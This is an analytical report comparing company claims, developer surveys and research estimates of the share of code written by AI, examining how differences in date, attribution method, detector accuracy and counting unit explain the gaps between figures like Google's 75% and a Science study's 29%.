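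Meeting such a target also wouldn't show AI's share of the code if Meta judges it engineer by engineer. In a team of ten, for example, nine engineers might each commit 1,000 lines, 80% of them from AI, while the tenth commits 9,000 lines without using AI. Nine of the ten engineers would have passed the 75% mark, but AI would have written 7,200 of the team's 18,000 lines, or 40%.

None of these three numbers is strong evidence, but they show that high shares aren't limited to the companies with the best-known AI models. Snap's 65% is within ten points of Google's figure for the same month.

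### What the speakers have to gain

Google announced its 75% figure to an audience of customers, at an event where it also introduced new AI chips and a platform on which businesses can run agents. Capacity's *Google Cloud declares pilot era over* (2026) reports that Pichai also told the audience Google was investing between $175 billion and $185 billion in 2026, up from $31 billion in 2022. He expected a little over half of the company's computing power for machine learning to go to the cloud business that year. If agents write three-quarters of Google's own code, that gives customers a reason to buy agents from Google and investors a reason to accept the spending.

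The October 2024 figure had a similar setting. McKenna begins with the complaint that technology companies were promoting AI on earnings calls without showing that it saved money or made anyone more productive. The figure, a quarter of new code, was a concrete answer to that complaint. Alphabet's shares rose by about 6% the next morning, though investors had plenty of other good news, including a 35% rise in cloud revenue.

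Google's engineers use the company's own Gemini models, but some employees of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, are allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to a Business Insider report cited by The Decoder. A team at Google DeepMind is working to help Google's coding tools catch up with Anthropic's. Google describes the 75% as "AI-generated" without specifying Gemini, so some of that code may have been written by a competitor's model. Anthropic's figure includes only code written by Claude.

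Employees can also be under pressure to use AI. Google considers the use of AI tools in some performance reviews, according to TechSpot. An engineer who knows this may ask an agent to make a change that she could have typed just as quickly. Counting that code as AI-written is accurate, but AI's share rises without the work getting any easier. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, but it doesn't say whether it encourages them to have Claude write those lines.

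Anthropic sells Claude Code, so a high share is good publicity for it too. Its less common motive is to get governments and other developers to take seriously the possibility that AI development might eventually continue without people. *When AI builds itself* argues that this could happen because AI is taking over more and more of the work. The share of code that Claude writes is one of the main pieces of evidence for that argument, so a low number would have weakened it.

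However, these motives don't fit everything the companies have published. Anthropic's leaders had already told the public 90% or more. The company could have repeated that figure with little objection, but it chose a narrower, lower one, explained what it included, and admitted that its attribution was incomplete. Google did something similar, perhaps unintentionally, in October 2024, when Pichai told investors "more than a quarter". Google's engineers had published 50% in June, with a formula to support it, and Pichai would have used their figure if he had only wanted the biggest defensible number.

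This makes it less likely that either company invented its figures or picked the most flattering calculation available, but it doesn't prove that the figures are right. Anthropic gave up very little by publishing the lower number, because 80% supports its argument almost as well as 90% does, and the word "conservative" encourages readers to assume that the true number is higher.

### What outsiders can check

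Outsiders can confirm who said what and when, and check a company's statements against each other. By comparing Google's statements, they can see that its engineers and its chief executive used different calculations in 2024. Pichai probably had a real count behind his first figure, because he gave it on an earnings call, where American executives who mislead investors risk being sued. But the risk is smaller when a phrase such as "generated by AI" has no fixed meaning, since it is hard to show that an undefined number is false.

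Koren and colleagues put the Google and Anthropic statements next to the estimate by Daniotti and colleagues, and treat the GitHub data as independent confirmation that AI coding has spread quickly. The data do confirm that, but they can't show how much code AI writes at either company because they include none of the companies' private code.

Outsiders still can't check the count itself, and neither company has published an error rate for it. Semafor, reporting Pichai's claims about the speed of the change, called the time horizons "pretty impossible to fact-check".

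The companies could have their figures checked without giving away their software. By 2024, Google's logs recorded individual edits, pastes, reviews and the changes engineers submitted, according to Chandra and Tabachnyk. Google could publish its counting rule and let an independent auditor apply it to a small random sample of merged lines. If AI had written 75% of the code, a sample of 1,000 lines drawn independently at random would give a result within three percentage points of the true share about 95 times in 100. Tracing each line to its origin would take much longer than drawing the sample, and the auditor would still depend on the company's logs being complete.

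## What the figures show when the dates match

The code in the *Science* estimate is about sixteen months older than the code in Google's 75% figure and about seventeen months older than the code in Anthropic's figure of more than 80%. AI coding tools improved a great deal in that time, so the difference in dates might explain most of the gap. If it does, figures for the same date should be close together, even though different people produced them in different ways.

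Seven figures describe code from the months around the end of 2024:

| Whose code | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Google, characters entered in the editor | June 2024 | 50% |
| Google, new code | October 2024 | More than 25% |
| US developers on GitHub, new Python functions | End of 2024 | 29% |
| Anthropic, merged lines | Before February 2025 | Low single digits |
| Google, new code | April 2025 | Around 30% |
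| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% |
| Google, suggested by AI and accepted | May 2025 | More than 30% |

Four of the six company figures are close to the study's estimate of 29%. The other two differ from it by more than 20 points. Google's engineers published a figure of 50%, and Anthropic's was in the low single digits. Pichai's statements in early 2025 were in line with the study's estimate.

### "Remarkably similar"

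In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues called their American estimate "remarkably similar" to the rates that Microsoft and Google claimed for their own coding. They kept the phrase in *Science* but named Microsoft and Amazon there.

The switch to Amazon looks like a mistake. The preprint's source for Google was a May 2025 New York Times article about programmers at Amazon, and the published paper cites the same article for Amazon. A reprint, *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!* (2025), gives an AI share only for Google, whose spokesperson said that AI had suggested, and developers had accepted, more than 30% of the company's code. The Amazon engineers describe higher output goals and shorter deadlines, and one says his team is about half the size it was a year earlier but must use AI to produce roughly the same amount of code. None of them gives a percentage, so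 the comparison rests on Microsoft and Google, as it did in the preprint.

In *Science*, the authors say the match makes them more confident that their findings hold outside open-source Python.

### Could the match be a coincidence?

The match is not strong evidence, because the researchers and the companies counted different things. The researchers counted whole Python functions in public projects. Google and Microsoft were describing private code in many languages, and neither had said what unit it used. The figures could still match if these differences happened to cancel out. For example, AI might have written a smaller share of Google's functions than of GitHub's, while Google's count also included partial lines from autocomplete.

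In April 2022, Stack Overflow (2022) reported that Copilot had suggested more than 35% of newly written Java and Python code on GitHub since June 2021. That is close to the figures from early 2025, but the *Science* team estimated the American share for 2022 at about 5%. The 35% probably covered only people who had Copilot switched on, and they may not have kept the code it suggested.

The match also means less if Daniotti and colleagues had many company figures to choose from. If a company's figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 60%, it has a one in six chance of landing within five points of 29%, and two companies' figures have a one in 36 chance of both doing so. But if six companies had published figures and they mentioned any two that matched, the chance of finding at least two would be about one in four. Nothing suggests that Daniotti and colleagues went looking for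 a match, and they couldn't have known Anthropic's early figure, which came out a year after the preprint. However, Google's 50% had been public for a year by then, and they don't mention it in their comparison.

The pace also matches, which is a better argument against coincidence. Google's share rose by about five points between October 2024 and April 2025, while the American share in the study had been rising by two or three points a quarter. Programmers inside and outside Google were getting similar tools at about the same time, so one would expect a similar rise. But Google's figures, "more than a quarter" and "around 30%", are both rounded, so the real increase could have been two points or six. The match gives some support to 29% as a rough level for American programmers at the time, but it can't show that the researchers and the companies measured the same thing.

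### Anthropic's low early figure

Anthropic's early figure, in the low single digits, is harder to reconcile with the others. If it measured the same thing as the 29% estimate, engineers at a company that builds AI models were using AI for about a tenth as large a share of their code as the average American Python developer on GitHub, which is hard to believe.

More likely, the early figure reflects what Anthropic's systems recorded more than what its engineers used. Anthropic admits that its attribution pipeline has gaps, and the pipeline probably missed code pasted from a chat window. This explanation is an inference, and the company doesn't state it. The figure also covers only Claude, so it would leave out any code an engineer accepted from another company's autocomplete.

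The gaps would have to be large to account for the whole difference. If the true AI share was 29% and the pipeline attributed 3 of every 100 merged lines to Claude, it missed 26 AI-written lines for every 3 it found.

Anthropic's flat output through 2024 is compatible with either a low or a fairly high AI share of its code. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb only in 2025. If chatbots had been writing a quarter of the code by 2024, output should perhaps have risen earlier, but the *Science* team associated a 29% share with only 3.6% more commits. An increase of that size would be hard to see in a chart where output later grows eightfold.

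The engineers may also have used Claude less than GitHub's developers used AI. A chatbot can use only the code someone pastes into it, which makes it less useful in a large private codebase than in a small public project. The true share for 2024 may well lie between the low single digits and 29%. Anthropic could find out by running a classifier like the one in *Science* on the code it merged that year, which wouldn't require a record of where the code came from.

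The later figures don't settle the question. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code unit, said in October 2025 that Claude Code wrote most of the code, but he declined to give a percentage (Michigan Public, 2025). If the early figure is right, Claude's share rose from a few percent to more than half in about eight months, but the rise was smaller if that figure missed a lot of pasted code.

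### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

The best way to find out how much of the later gap is due to the date would be to extend the *Science* series to the spring of 2026. The *Science* paper describes its method as a way to monitor AI use in real time, but its published data stop at the end of 2024. Most of the outside evidence for the next eighteen months comes from surveys in which developers estimate what share of their own code is written by AI.

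The 42% average for code that AI "generated or significantly assisted" in 2025 comes from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Sonar surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025, and 979 of them answered the question, which was about code they had "committed or contributed". They recalled shares of 6% for 2023 and 19% for 2024, and expected 55% for 2026.

Everyone in the sample had used AI at work in the past year, so the average leaves out people who never use it. Sonar, the sponsor, also has an interest in the result, because it sells software that checks code and argues in the report that AI code needs more checking. In a summary on its website, Sonar says that AI accounts for 42% of committed code, omitting both "significantly assisted" and the restriction to AI users.

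Sonar's respondents put the share for 2024 at 19%, ten points below the *Science* study's American figure. That is surprisingly low, because Sonar's wording is broader and its sample includes only AI users. But Sonar surveyed developers worldwide, and 19% is within the study's range of 12% to 29% across six countries. The respondents were also recalling the previous year and may have underestimated how much they already used AI.

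JetBrains, which makes code editors and sells AI features for them, ran a much larger survey between May and July 2026. It asked over 15,000 professional developers: "What percentage of the code that you produced last month for work was...?" The developers gave separate answers for three kinds of code. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports averages of about 47% for code fully generated by AI agents, 38% for code written with some AI assistance, and 27% for code written without any.

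The three averages add up to 112%, mainly because people chose ranges and JetBrains used the middle of each. A developer whose real split was 90%, 5% and 5% would tick 81–99%, 1–20% and 1–20%, which JetBrains would count as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, or 111%. Scaling the averages down in proportion to total 100% puts the share written entirely by agents at about 42%. Adding the AI-assisted code brings it to 76%, almost exactly Google's figure, though the two figures measure different things.

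JetBrains weighted the answers to represent developers worldwide and to avoid overcounting people who know its products. Developers who mainly use Java or Python reported that agents wrote 48–51% of their code, close to the overall average. Python therefore doesn't seem unusual in this respect, which eases one possible concern about extending the *Science* estimate to other languages.

Other patterns also differed from those in the *Science* study. China had the lowest share of the six countries at the end of 2024, but in 2026 JetBrains found that 32–35% of developers in East Asia, particularly in China, Japan and South Korea, had agents write more than 80% of their code. In Europe and the UK, about 16% did. Senior developers were more likely than juniors to have agents write nearly all their code, whereas in the *Science* data GitHub's newcomers had used AI the most. Agents may have changed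 who uses AI heavily, or the surveys may reach different people from those who post Python on GitHub. Either way, it would be risky to assume that the study's trends continued.

Both surveys also average developers' answers without weighting them by how much code each developer produces. Suppose one developer produces 8,000 lines in a month, 90% of them from an agent, and another produces 2,000, 10% of them from an agent. The average of their answers is 50%, but agents wrote 7,400 of the 10,000 lines, or 74%. If heavy users of agents produce more code, as Anthropic's rising output suggests, a survey will understate AI's share of the lines.

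### The same question every quarter

DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, repeats its survey each quarter. It counts code as AI-written if AI generated it and the developer merged it without major rewrites, a stricter definition than Sonar's.

DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* puts the average share of code written by AI at 22% across 266 companies in the last quarter of 2025. The share reached 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026). DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports 51.9% for the second quarter and attributes the rise to newer models, better tools, practice, and companies' orders to use AI.

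The AI share may not have grown so suddenly. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (July 2026) gives 24% and 34% for the two earlier quarters instead of 22% and 27.4%, possibly because the sample of companies had changed. On those figures, the share rose 18 points in the second quarter rather than 24 or 25, which is still very fast.

These answers may also not match actual use closely. In the last quarter of 2025, people who used AI coding assistants daily said AI wrote 24% of their merged code, while people who used them monthly said just over 20%. Someone who uses a tool once a month is unlikely to get a fifth of their code from it. DX interprets the answers as the proportion of coding work that people delegate to AI, not as a literal measure of output. It warns that developers may undercount code that agents write on their own, or overcount if they think their employer wants to see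 AI use.

| Survey | Period | What people estimated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 2025 | Code generated or significantly assisted by AI | 42% |
| DX | October–December 2025 | Merged AI code without major rewrites | 22% |
| DX | January–March 2026 | The same | 27.4% |
| DX | April–June 2026 | The same | 51.9% |
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | Code fully generated by agents | 47% |

Smaller or less representative surveys also mostly show that the share rose quickly. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) reports that the average share of AI-generated code rose from 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. The survey was open to anyone, and its organisers warn that developers who already care about AI were more likely to fill it in. In June 2026, New Relic, which sells software-monitoring tools, released a survey of 200 American managers at companies that already used AI for software engineering.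 EconoTimes reports that 67% of them said AI generated or significantly refactored between 51% and 75% of their organisations' weekly code.

LeadDev, which publishes and holds conferences for engineering managers, found much less. Its *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (April 2026) reported that most teams used AI for a quarter of their code or less, with small startups using it much more than large organisations. This share is close to DX's average for the first quarter, so LeadDev and JetBrains may disagree partly because so much changed in the spring.

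### Measured shares are much rarer

None of these organisations counted the code. In October 2026, EconoTimes concluded that no one had yet measured AI's share across the industry, and that averaging the published percentages wouldn't produce it. Some web pages don't distinguish counts from surveys. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* (2026) describes a figure of 26.9%, up from 22% in the previous quarter, as a direct measurement. These numbers are so close to DX's 22% and 27.4% that they probably come from DX's data, which it collected by asking developers. DX has promised an automatic count from companies' own systems.

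Some coding agents label the changes they make on GitHub, so researchers can count the labels. In August 2026, Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, found such labels on 21% of the 600 most recent public pull requests (proposals to merge changes). It found them on 17.8% of a larger sample of 1,990. The difference could easily be chance, since a random sample of 600 has a margin of error of about three points.

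Labels are much rarer on commits to projects that a lot of other software depends on. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) reports signs of AI on 12,720 of 308,354 commits to such projects, or 4.1%. The same method detected them on 1.1% of commits in a separate sample of fifteen projects chosen by the analyst firm RedMonk.

These counts give a minimum for AI use, and probably a very low one. A label appears only if the tool adds it and the developer keeps it, and autocomplete and pasted code normally don't produce one. Maintainers of important projects may also be more cautious about AI than most developers. Even so, the counts ranged from about 1% to 21% in the same year that developers told JetBrains agents wrote nearly half their code. That difference makes it more plausible that Anthropic's records once missed most of what Claude contributed.

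### How much of the gap the date explains

Google's 75%, for April 2026, is 46 percentage points higher than the study's 29%, for the end of 2024. Comparing the two at either date would remove the effect of the time between them.

Using Google's figure from the same date as the Science estimate closes the gap almost completely, since Google's share was then between 25% and 30%. But this treats everything that has changed at Google since as due to the difference in dates, including any change in how the company counts AI-written code and any lead its engineers have gained over other programmers in using AI.

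Bringing the study's figure forward avoids that problem, but requires a guess about growth after 2024:

| Assumed growth | AI share in April 2026 | Part of the 46 points explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 points a quarter, as in the study | 40–45% | 11–16 points |
| 23 points a year, as Sonar's respondents reported for 2024 to 2025 | About 60% | 31 points |
| 28 points a year, as in the State of Web Dev AI survey | About 66% | 37 points |

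The study's pace is probably too slow, because it predates the spread of coding agents. The two survey rates are probably too fast for developers in general, since Sonar surveyed only AI users and the web survey attracted enthusiasts. JetBrains' 48–51% for Java and Python developers falls between these results, although it is worldwide and counts only code written entirely by agents.

The most reasonable guess seems to be that AI wrote 50–60% of American open-source Python in April 2026. If so, the difference in dates explains 21 to 31 of the 46 points between the study and Google, or roughly half to two-thirds, and leaves a gap of 15 to 25 points. The remaining gap for Anthropic would be at least 20 to 30 points. Using Anthropic's 2024 figure instead reverses the gap, because its recorded share was then about 26 points below the study's.

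Figures with nearly the same date can also differ by as much as Google's remaining gap. Sonar's respondents estimated 42% for 2025, while DX's respondents estimated 22% for the last three months of that year.

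## What counts as written by AI

Different rules for what counts as AI-written may explain part of the gap that the dates don't. People can disagree about whether AI wrote a piece of code even when they are looking at the same code. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over an open-source media player. A contributor proposed a change that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The project's maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. But the commits carried no label from a coding agent, and the contributor claimed to have used AI only for autocomplete. Horikawa and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which account is true.

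The maintainer judged the code by its appearance, as a classifier does. Under this definition, code is AI-written if it resembles code known to have come from an AI. Attribution relies instead on a record that a tool left, such as a log entry or a label on a commit. Self-report relies on what people say in a survey or in a comment beside the code, so it depends on their memory, their honesty and their own idea of what counts as writing something.

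The *Science* study's 29% is based on how the code looks. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is based on records, and Google's 75% most likely is too. The averages from Sonar, DX and JetBrains are based on self-reports.

### Five hard cases

If an agent writes a function, labels the commit and nobody touches the code again, all three notions should give the same answer. They come apart in cases like these, each involving a twelve-line function:

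| What happened | Classifier | Attribution | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer types eleven lines and accepts one from autocomplete | Human | One line AI in an editor's log; no trace in the public history | Human, or "some AI assistance" if the survey offers it |
| An AI writes the function and an engineer rewrites half of it | Either, depending on whose style is stronger | All AI if she rewrites it before a labelled commit; half AI if she does so later and the count goes line by line | Either; she may consider it her own |
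| An engineer writes the function and an agent reformats it | Possibly AI | AI, for every line the agent changed | Human |
| An engineer retypes a chatbot's answer | AI | Human | AI, if she thinks it worth mentioning |
| An agent writes the function and an engineer merges it under her own name | AI | AI in a complete company log; human in the public history, unless the agent's label survives | AI |

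In the reformatted function, unlike the retyped one, the engineer made every decision about what the code does, but the agent changed the spacing, the line breaks and perhaps the comments. A classifier reads those comments, and a simple log records every line the agent touched as the agent's. Reformatting could also bring old code into the *Science* count, because a function counts as new if a commit changes more than 80% of its lines.

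When an engineer retypes a chatbot's twelve-line answer, the AI decided what to write, but the log records the lines as typed. Google's 2024 formula would have counted them as human-written.

The right answer depends on the purpose. Someone looking for mistakes a particular model tends to make needs to know where the text came from, so the retyped function matters and the reformatted one mostly doesn't. Someone estimating how much typing AI saves wouldn't count the retyped function, because a person still had to type it.

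### Classifiers on unfamiliar code

Other researchers have put classifiers through much harder tests than the *Science* team did. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) collected two million code samples in nine programming languages, with AI code from 77 models. In one test, they trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tried them on other languages and other kinds of software.

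The detectors' F1 scores combine the fraction of flagged code that is AI-written with the fraction of AI-written code that is flagged. Macro F1 averages this score for AI code with the equivalent score for human code. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Code in the test | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar language, familiar kind of software | 0.63 |
| Unfamiliar language, familiar kind of software | 0.42 |
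| Familiar language, unfamiliar kind of software | 0.20 |
| Both unfamiliar | 0.21 |

Random guessing scored 0.46 on the whole test, higher than any of the trained detectors. The averages include some weak detectors, and scores on familiar code varied so widely that the best detector must have scored far above 0.63. Whenever all the detectors misclassified the same sample, it was human code labeled as AI code.

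These results weaken the 29% estimate less than they seem to. Daniotti and colleagues trained their classifier mainly on Python functions from GitHub and applied it to Python functions from GitHub, so the language and the kind of software changed little. The results matter more for anyone who wants to run such a classifier on a company's private code. Anthropic, for instance, would first need to train it on human-written code from its own early years.

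Training a detector on more kinds of code helps. In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) trained one detector only on general-purpose software. It had a score, on a similar F1 measure, of 0.99 on other general-purpose software and 0.54 on programming puzzles. The same kind of detector, trained on general-purpose software, puzzles and research code together, scored 0.99 on the software, 0.98 on the puzzles and 0.88 on the research code.

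*AICD Bench* gives only indirect evidence about unfamiliar models. It tests whether a detector can identify the family of the model that wrote the code, such as Google's Gemini or Meta's Llama. The average score was 0.149 for models the detectors had trained on and 0.046 for new models from the same families. A detector could fail this test and still correctly identify code as AI-written, and mistaking one AI for another doesn't affect an estimate of the AI share.

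The best detector on this test correctly identified 99.6% of the human code. It mistook for human code 0.6% of the code from OpenAI's models, 8.1% from Gemini models, and 47.6% from StarCoder, a family of open models trained mostly on people's public code. A classifier's true positive rate is therefore an average across the models developers use, and it can change when developers switch models, even if the classifier and the models themselves stay the same.

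Detectors also often misclassify code of mixed authorship. Orel and colleagues gave the detectors a separate category for human code that an AI had completed or rewritten. The best detector put 39.1% of this hybrid code in the right category, and labelled 58.1% as entirely AI-written and about 2% as entirely human. A classifier with just two labels, like the one in *Science*, would probably count most such functions as AI-written. The test didn't cover AI code that a person had rewritten.

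To find a single accepted line, a detector has to classify pieces of code smaller than a function. Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, took 4,196 Python files that people had written before AI coding tools existed and had language models replace passages, so that 17% of the lines overall were AI-written. The better of two detectors reached an F1 of at most 0.56 when judging line by line, and 0.48 when judging each unbroken run of lines by the same author. The other detector caught 99% of the substantial lines that one of the models had written, but only 27% of the lines it flagged came from the AI. Neither detector was accurate enough to identify an accepted completion reliably.

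### When a classifier ages

A classifier learns to recognize code from the models that exist when it is trained. If it is still used as new models arrive, it may miss more and more AI code, while the correction formula still uses the old error rates.

Suppose that AI really writes 75% of the functions in some body of code. The classifier once caught 90% of AI-written functions, but it catches only 60% of those from newer models. It still wrongly flags 8% of human-written functions. Out of 1,000 functions, it flags 450 of the 750 that AI wrote and 20 of the 250 that people wrote, for a total of 470, or 47%. The researchers, who don't know that the classifier has aged, put the old rates into the formula:

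(47 − 8) / (90 − 8) = 39 / 82, or about 48%

With these rates, the formula would report 48% when the true share is 75%. It always returns about 63% of the true share, so the error in percentage points grows as AI code becomes more common. If the classifier had been accurate when the share was 29% and its accuracy had then fallen to these rates, a rise of 46 points would look like a rise of 19.

The result would also seem believable, because a reader could compare the 48% with the 47% that JetBrains' developers gave for code written entirely by agents and conclude that two independent methods agreed.

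This example uses invented rates to show an error that could happen, not one found in the published 29%, which describes code from 2024 and comes from a classifier trained on models of about that time. Extending the series to 2026 without retraining the classifier and remeasuring its error rates would risk this error. Commits that agents have labelled as their own would be a useful test of the classifier because they are real AI code from the right period, although developers who leave the labels on may not be typical.

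An old classifier can also fail in the other direction. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three existing detectors on 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and seven AI solutions. Two of the detectors labeled nearly everything AI-written, including the human solutions. Djire interprets this as a sign that detectors expire, but the AI solutions came from tools such as ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and StarCoder, in a dataset published in 2024. The failure is stronger evidence that the detectors didn't transfer to a new set of problems than that newer models had made them outdated.

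This failure is at least easy to notice, because the formula above would give an AI share of 112% if a classifier flagged every function.

### The traces that agents leave

Attribution avoids the question of style, but it requires a record. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched for such records in World of Code, a research archive of more than 180 million public code projects from GitHub and similar sites. They looked for twelve agents in copies of the archive from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. Agents leave four kinds of trace, and the researchers checked a sample of each by hand, 495 items in all.

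| Trace | Example | Correct matches in the April 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits from its own account | An email address belonging to Claude Code | 100% |
| The commit message contains a standard phrase | "Generated with Claude Code" | 90.5% |
| The developer's name carries a tag | "(aider)", for the agent Aider | 86.8% |
| The project contains a settings file for the agent | A file named CLAUDE.md | 92% |

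The last figure is the share of files that really were settings files for the agent, which doesn't prove that anyone used it.

Each of these traces reveals only a fraction of what agents do. In the October 2025 copy, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching for the agent's own account, which many adoption studies rely on, would have found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. They found nearly all the others through phrases in the commit message. The December 2024 archive contained only four Aider settings files, but 355 developers had Aider's tag on their names, and they had made 25,215 commits. Cursor had settings files in 28,909 projects, but the researchers could not trace any commits to it.

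Counts of AI-written code depend as much on where researchers look as on which trace they look for. A separate dataset of pull requests contains 814,522 from OpenAI's agent Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code, whereas Khosravani and Mockus found 843 commits from Codex and 850,157 from Claude Code. Codex normally delivers its work through a pull request, and many projects then squash the request, combining all its commits into a single new one without the agent's label. This is the fifth hard case on a very large scale, in which the history lists a person as the author of code the agent wrote.

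Even with all the methods together, the count is a minimum. Khosravani and Mockus could check how many of their matches were correct, but they could not tell how many agent commits left no trace. Between December 2025 and March 2026, traceable AI commits rose from 1.6% to 6.7% of activity, excluding conventional bots, in projects that had at least one such commit. The researchers selected these projects for having agent commits, so their share should be higher than average, but it is still far below the share that developers reported in surveys that spring.

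A label naming an agent is good evidence that the agent took part. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a hand check of 500 commits that named an agent as author or co-author, and all 500 were genuine. The label is weaker evidence of who wrote the code. Khosravani and Mockus sorted 146 correct matches from commit messages and found seven in which a person had written the code and listed the agent as a co-author. They put the other 139 in a category for commits that the agent had either written or automatically formatted, so a function that a person wrote and an agent only formatted could count as the agent's work.

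Labels also depend on software settings. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code users can replace its label with any text, and that Cursor users can turn its label off. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three releases in a row. Such changes can make the number of labelled commits jump or fall even when developers work as before.

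Horikawa and colleagues also tested whether a detector could recover missing labels. They gathered 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, hid the labels, and trained detectors to tell agents' commits from people's. The best detector had a ROC AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, so even a modest false alarm rate produced more false alarms than correct matches. At most a third of the commits that the best detector flagged were known to be an agent's. The true fraction may be higher, because some of the apparent false alarms could be agents' work that never had a label.

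The detectors relied mostly on the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical project, a Claude Code message was 73 words long and a person's was 10. When the detectors used only the changed code, their score dropped to 0.716. For Copilot's commits, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of them carried a standard message template, but it later recovered.

A company's logs should miss less AI-written code than GitHub's records do, because they can record what a tool does before anyone squashes a commit. Anthropic could hardly have attributed more than 80% of its merged lines to Claude if its records were as incomplete as GitHub's.

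### What developers declare

When records are missing, developers can say which code came from an AI, but few do so consistently. Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025), in *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, surveyed 111 developers who used AI coding tools. Of these, 13.5% always declared AI code in their projects, 63.1% sometimes did, and 23.4% never did.

Thirteen of the developers gave as a reason that they changed the AI's code so thoroughly that it became their own contribution. Thirteen thought a declaration was unnecessary because using AI was like looking something up in documentation or on a forum. People who think this way would leave out the half-rewritten function, and perhaps the retyped one. The sample is small, and more than a third of it came from Pakistan, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

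Declarations can also be too vague to count. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, collected 35,361 comments in which developers mentioned using AI. They read a sample and kept 500 comments after discarding 173 that weren't about AI use, including some about code by a human programmer named Claude. In 387 of the 500, the AI had helped to write the code. In 50 it had supplied knowledge or ideas, and in 48 its role was unclear. For example, "Suggested by Copilot" could refer to a whole function or to the idea behind it.

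Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, used similar comments to build a collection of AI code. They began with 44,616 files that mentioned an AI tool and kept 19,816. When they checked samples by hand, 88 of 100 files accepted by their rules belonged in the collection, as did 85 of 100 accepted by a language model. About one accepted file in eight was therefore included by mistake, even though the selection relied on developers' own comments.

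A survey avoids some of these difficulties, because developers risk less by disclosing AI use in an anonymous answer than in a permanent note in the code, and the question can specify what to include. Whether borderline code counts then depends on the wording. If an AI wrote a function and a person rewrote half of it, Sonar's "generated or significantly assisted" includes it, but DX's definition does not, because it excludes code with major rewrites.

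This probably explains part of the 20-point difference between the two surveys' 2025 averages. Sonar included only AI users, which may explain more of it.

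## Which code is counted, and whose

Two people who agree on the date and on which lines an AI wrote can still report very different AI shares if they include different code or count it in different units.

### One month at one company

Suppose a company merges 100,000 lines of code in a month. According to its records, a coding agent wrote 60,000. Conventional tools generated 10,000, and the other 30,000 came from the engineers' editors, including 6,000 lines of accepted autocomplete. The company also has 20,000 lines of scripts that it never merges, and AI wrote 19,000 of those.

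| What the company counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's lines out of all merged lines | 60,000 / 100,000 | 60% |
| The same, without build-generated lines | 60,000 / 90,000 | 67% |
| The same, with autocomplete counted as AI | 66,000 / 90,000 | 73% |
| The same, with the unmerged scripts added | 85,000 / 110,000 | 77% |
| The agent's functions out of all merged functions | 1,250 / 2,500 | 50% |
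| Commits with the agent's label out of all commits | 320 / 800 | 40% |

The first four rows all count lines, and differ only in which lines the company includes or credits to AI.

In the last two rows, only the unit is different. The agent wrote 1,250 functions and the engineers together wrote another 1,250, so the agent's share of functions is half, even though it wrote twice as many lines. Its commits are also larger. If all its lines are in labelled commits, those commits average about 190 lines, and the other 480 average about 80.

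Counting characters instead of lines changes the agent's share if its lines are, on average, longer or shorter than the rest. If the agent's lines averaged 36 characters and all other merged lines averaged 30, its share of the characters would be 64%.

### How large real commits are

AI's measured share of code can depend a lot on whether the unit is commits or lines. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 public GitHub projects for traces of coding agents. In projects with both settings files and labelled commits, the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines and the median human commit added 11. A quarter of the AI-assisted commits added more than 114 lines, and a quarter of the human ones added more than 41. In both comparisons, the AI-assisted figure is about 2.8 times the human one.

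If average commit sizes also differ by that ratio, a project in which 40% of commits are AI-assisted gets about 65% of its new lines from those commits. People will have written some of those lines, since a person can add to an agent's commit.

Code that developers mark as AI-written shows the opposite pattern. In one version of *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared commits containing such code with earlier human commits from the same projects and found that the AI commits changed fewer files and fewer lines. Most of the marked code came from general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so a typical commit may have contained one pasted function, while an agent can commit a whole feature at once. Counting commits therefore probably understates the code from agents and overstates the code from chatbots.

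Agents also differ in how many commits they make relative to pull requests. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) credits Google's agent Jules with 1.2 million pull requests and 1.3 million commits, and Devin with 161,000 pull requests and 523,000 commits. Jules has opened more than seven times as many pull requests as Devin but made about two and a half times as many commits. If a company switched from one to the other, AI's share of its commits could change even if AI wrote the same amount of code.

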